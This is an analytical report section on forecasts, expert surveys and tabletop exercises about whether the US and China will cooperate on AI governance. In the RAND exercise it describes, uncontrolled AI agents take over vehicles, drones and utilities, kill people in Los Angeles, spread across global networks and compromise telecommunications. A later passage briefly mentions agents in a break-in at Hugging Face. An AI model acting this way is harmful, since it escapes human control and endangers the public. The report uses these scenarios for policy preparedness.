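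## Forecasts, expert surveys and crisis exercises on AI cooperation

The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no limits on AI, but they still might. Forecasters have estimated the chances, specialists have answered surveys, and officials have taken part in AI crisis exercises.

### The chance of a US–China treaty

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's estimates of how likely future events are. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" and has both countries as members. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is nearly the same, but the two countries only have to sign.

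| Deadline | Both are members (October 2024) | Both are members (July 2025) | Both have signed (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 1% | Resolved "no" | 1% |
| **2030** | 20% | 19% | 35% |
| **2035** | 30% | 30% | 58% |
| **2040** | 37% | 40% | 70% |

A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with Kyoto, so the last column should be higher. If the difference in wording explains the whole gap, forecasters gave a treaty signed by 2040 a roughly 40% chance of still lacking one of the two countries as a member. That is possible, since two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but the two groups of forecasters may also simply have disagreed.

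By June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. This question has an earlier deadline than the other two and requires an agreement that limits AI, whereas a treaty that only monitored AI would satisfy the others.

Few of these questions have resolved. Besides the one with the 2025 deadline, Metaculus asked how likely a US–China AI treaty was if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. Eleven people forecast 1%, the condition was met, and no treaty followed. Both forecasts were right, but they are a very weak test of skill, because even if the true chance had been 10% each time, there would still have been an 81% chance of no treaty in either case.

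### Why precedents give such different answers

Forecasters often start with how often an event has happened before. If it has not happened in *n* years of records, they can use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m* years.

Three years have passed since the Bletchley summit without a binding US–China agreement on AI. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an agreement in the next three years at 3/7, or 43%. But the two countries have never concluded a binding bilateral treaty to limit a weapon in the 47 years since they established diplomatic relations in 1979. Counting from 1979 gives 3/51, or about 6%.

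The Metaculus forecasts for 2030 fall between these two figures. Forecasters also consider politics and technology, but they have too few similar cases to tell which starting point is better. A forecast of 19% is therefore much less reliable than a 19% chance of rain, which meteorologists can check against thousands of similar days.

### National restrictions and major accidents

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and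 75% by 2034.

The 50% figure is more than twice the 19% Metaculus forecast for a treaty by the same year. The gap makes sense because one government can restrict a release without anyone else's consent. Those who expected a restriction to come late argued that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

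The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models came on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. The institute ruled that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but the order was very similar to the event in the question and came years before the median forecaster expected that event.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would, by 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

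These figures bear on the argument that states need a crisis before they accept serious limits. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a roughly 31% chance of a major AI accident by 2035. If half of such accidents led to a US–China treaty, a generous assumption, the chance of a treaty arising this way would be about 15%. Metaculus puts the overall chance of a treaty by then at 30%. If both forecasts are right, there is a good chance of a treaty without a disaster on that scale, perhaps after a smaller incident.

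### What foreign policy specialists expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, from 0 (each major country runs its own competing system) to 100 (all major countries follow common rules with enforcement). The median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents chose a score below 50.

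A score of 29 describes a world with some common rules and a lot of fragmentation, much like a weak regime complex. It does not mean there is a 29% chance of a treaty.

More respondents chose a US–China deal than any other route to a binding agreement among many countries. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call this "a dim prospect". They also write that more than 70% of respondents considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results show only that more than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent if it happened, and that a similar share said the same of a binding treaty.

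The respondents were fairly evenly divided on how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and so on how many an agreement would have to cover. Forty-six per cent expected only two or three, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected the smaller number, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the majority of the older group is right, a deal between the United States and China would leave out most of the actors able to build frontier AI.

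The survey is a poor guide to opinion outside the United States. Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Seventy-three per cent considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with technical developments in AI.

The public seems more supportive of international rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws to be part of it. But people can support a law in a survey without having to accept its drawbacks. An American who wants international rules may still oppose a treaty that lets China catch up, and the Chinese government does not have to win elections.

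### American officials face a rogue AI

RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises in which players advise the US president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. It reports 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad coalition against them. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down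 networks. The United States could not easily prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups then called cooperation with China vital, and players suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

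Four out of four is impressive, but the scenario made cooperation unusually easy to choose. The organisers told the players for certain that no government was behind the attack, something a real president might not learn for months. They also gave the two countries a common enemy. Nobody played China, so the exercise shows that Americans would ask for help but does not test whether China would give it.

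### When players choose to race

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report in the same series, covers six runs of a scenario without a common enemy. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then says it has already achieved it and asks the government for support.

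This time the players split between those who worried most about safety, who would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, and those who worried most about falling behind, who wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Their choices also depended on how long they thought the first country's lead would last. Game theorists reached much the same conclusion mathematically, and the exercise adds some evidence that people with policy experience reason this way.

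*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a crisis exercise with 119 participants. The players faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while several states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a country can largely build for itself. A shared danger therefore does not always lead officials to seek an international agreement first.

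In Intelligence Rising, a game whose designers began work in 2018, players take the roles of governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Facilitators who had run 43 games by 2024 reported that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had started with strong reasons to compete.

That lesson comes partly from the rules, because the designers decided how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much safety work would help. If they had assumed that AI was easy to control, racing would have ended well more often. We can learn more from such games about how people behave once they believe in a danger than about how great the danger is. Girven, who works on the RAND exercises and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, also says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

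### Exercises in Europe and Malaysia

Officials outside the two leading powers have rehearsed crises over which they have less control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the company that built it. Officials could put pressure on that company, but they lost that leverage when a competitor published an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards.

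The officials agreed that they needed help from other countries but found international negotiations too slow to be useful during the crisis. They wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

In Malaysia, coordination was difficult even within one government. *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026), by the think tank ISIS Malaysia, reports on a September 2025 exercise in which security agencies, regulators and businesses responded to four weeks of simulated cyberattacks and disinformation. The organisers had invited the agencies to work together, but each mostly kept to its own job. ISIS Malaysia noted that such attacks can spread within hours, while coordination between agencies usually takes days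 or weeks. It also found "glaring blind spots" on geopolitics.

The exercise itself may have produced some of this, since people assigned a role tend to stay in it, and ISIS Malaysia acknowledges that a lack of time affected the design. Still, an international hotline will not help agencies much if they do not know whom to call in their own capital.

### How the expectations compare with 2026

Pessimists about binding limits have been right so far. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and the two countries still had none by 5 December. Specialists disagreed about whether to seek one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted US-China talks on AI to constrain China's AI development and,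 to a lesser extent, America's. The article objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation.

Pessimists have sometimes failed to foresee small steps towards cooperation. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* recalls that, before ChatGPT, people feared their adversaries were putting AI in control of nuclear weapons, or close to it. Few of them would have predicted the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, though it does not prove their fears wrong.

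In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents that closely resembles the one RAND's players had asked for a year earlier. The exercises may not have influenced it, but players in one run raised a practical problem that the announcement left open. They pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so governments would need a separate, secure way to talk.

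The break-in at Hugging Face happened a month after the Council on Foreign Relations survey closed, but it was too mild to test respondents' expectations about a serious accident. It also differed from RAND's scenario because the agents belonged to a known American company and were not spreading through China's networks, so Beijing had no urgent reason to help.

Forecasting questions about treaties do not capture most of these developments, because the answer is still "no" if governments set up only a hotline or a dialogue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a more suitable project, in which experienced Metaculus forecasters estimated whether particular confidence-building measures between the United States and China would succeed. A useful question now would be whether both governments will confirm by the end of 2027 that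 they have tested the incident channel.
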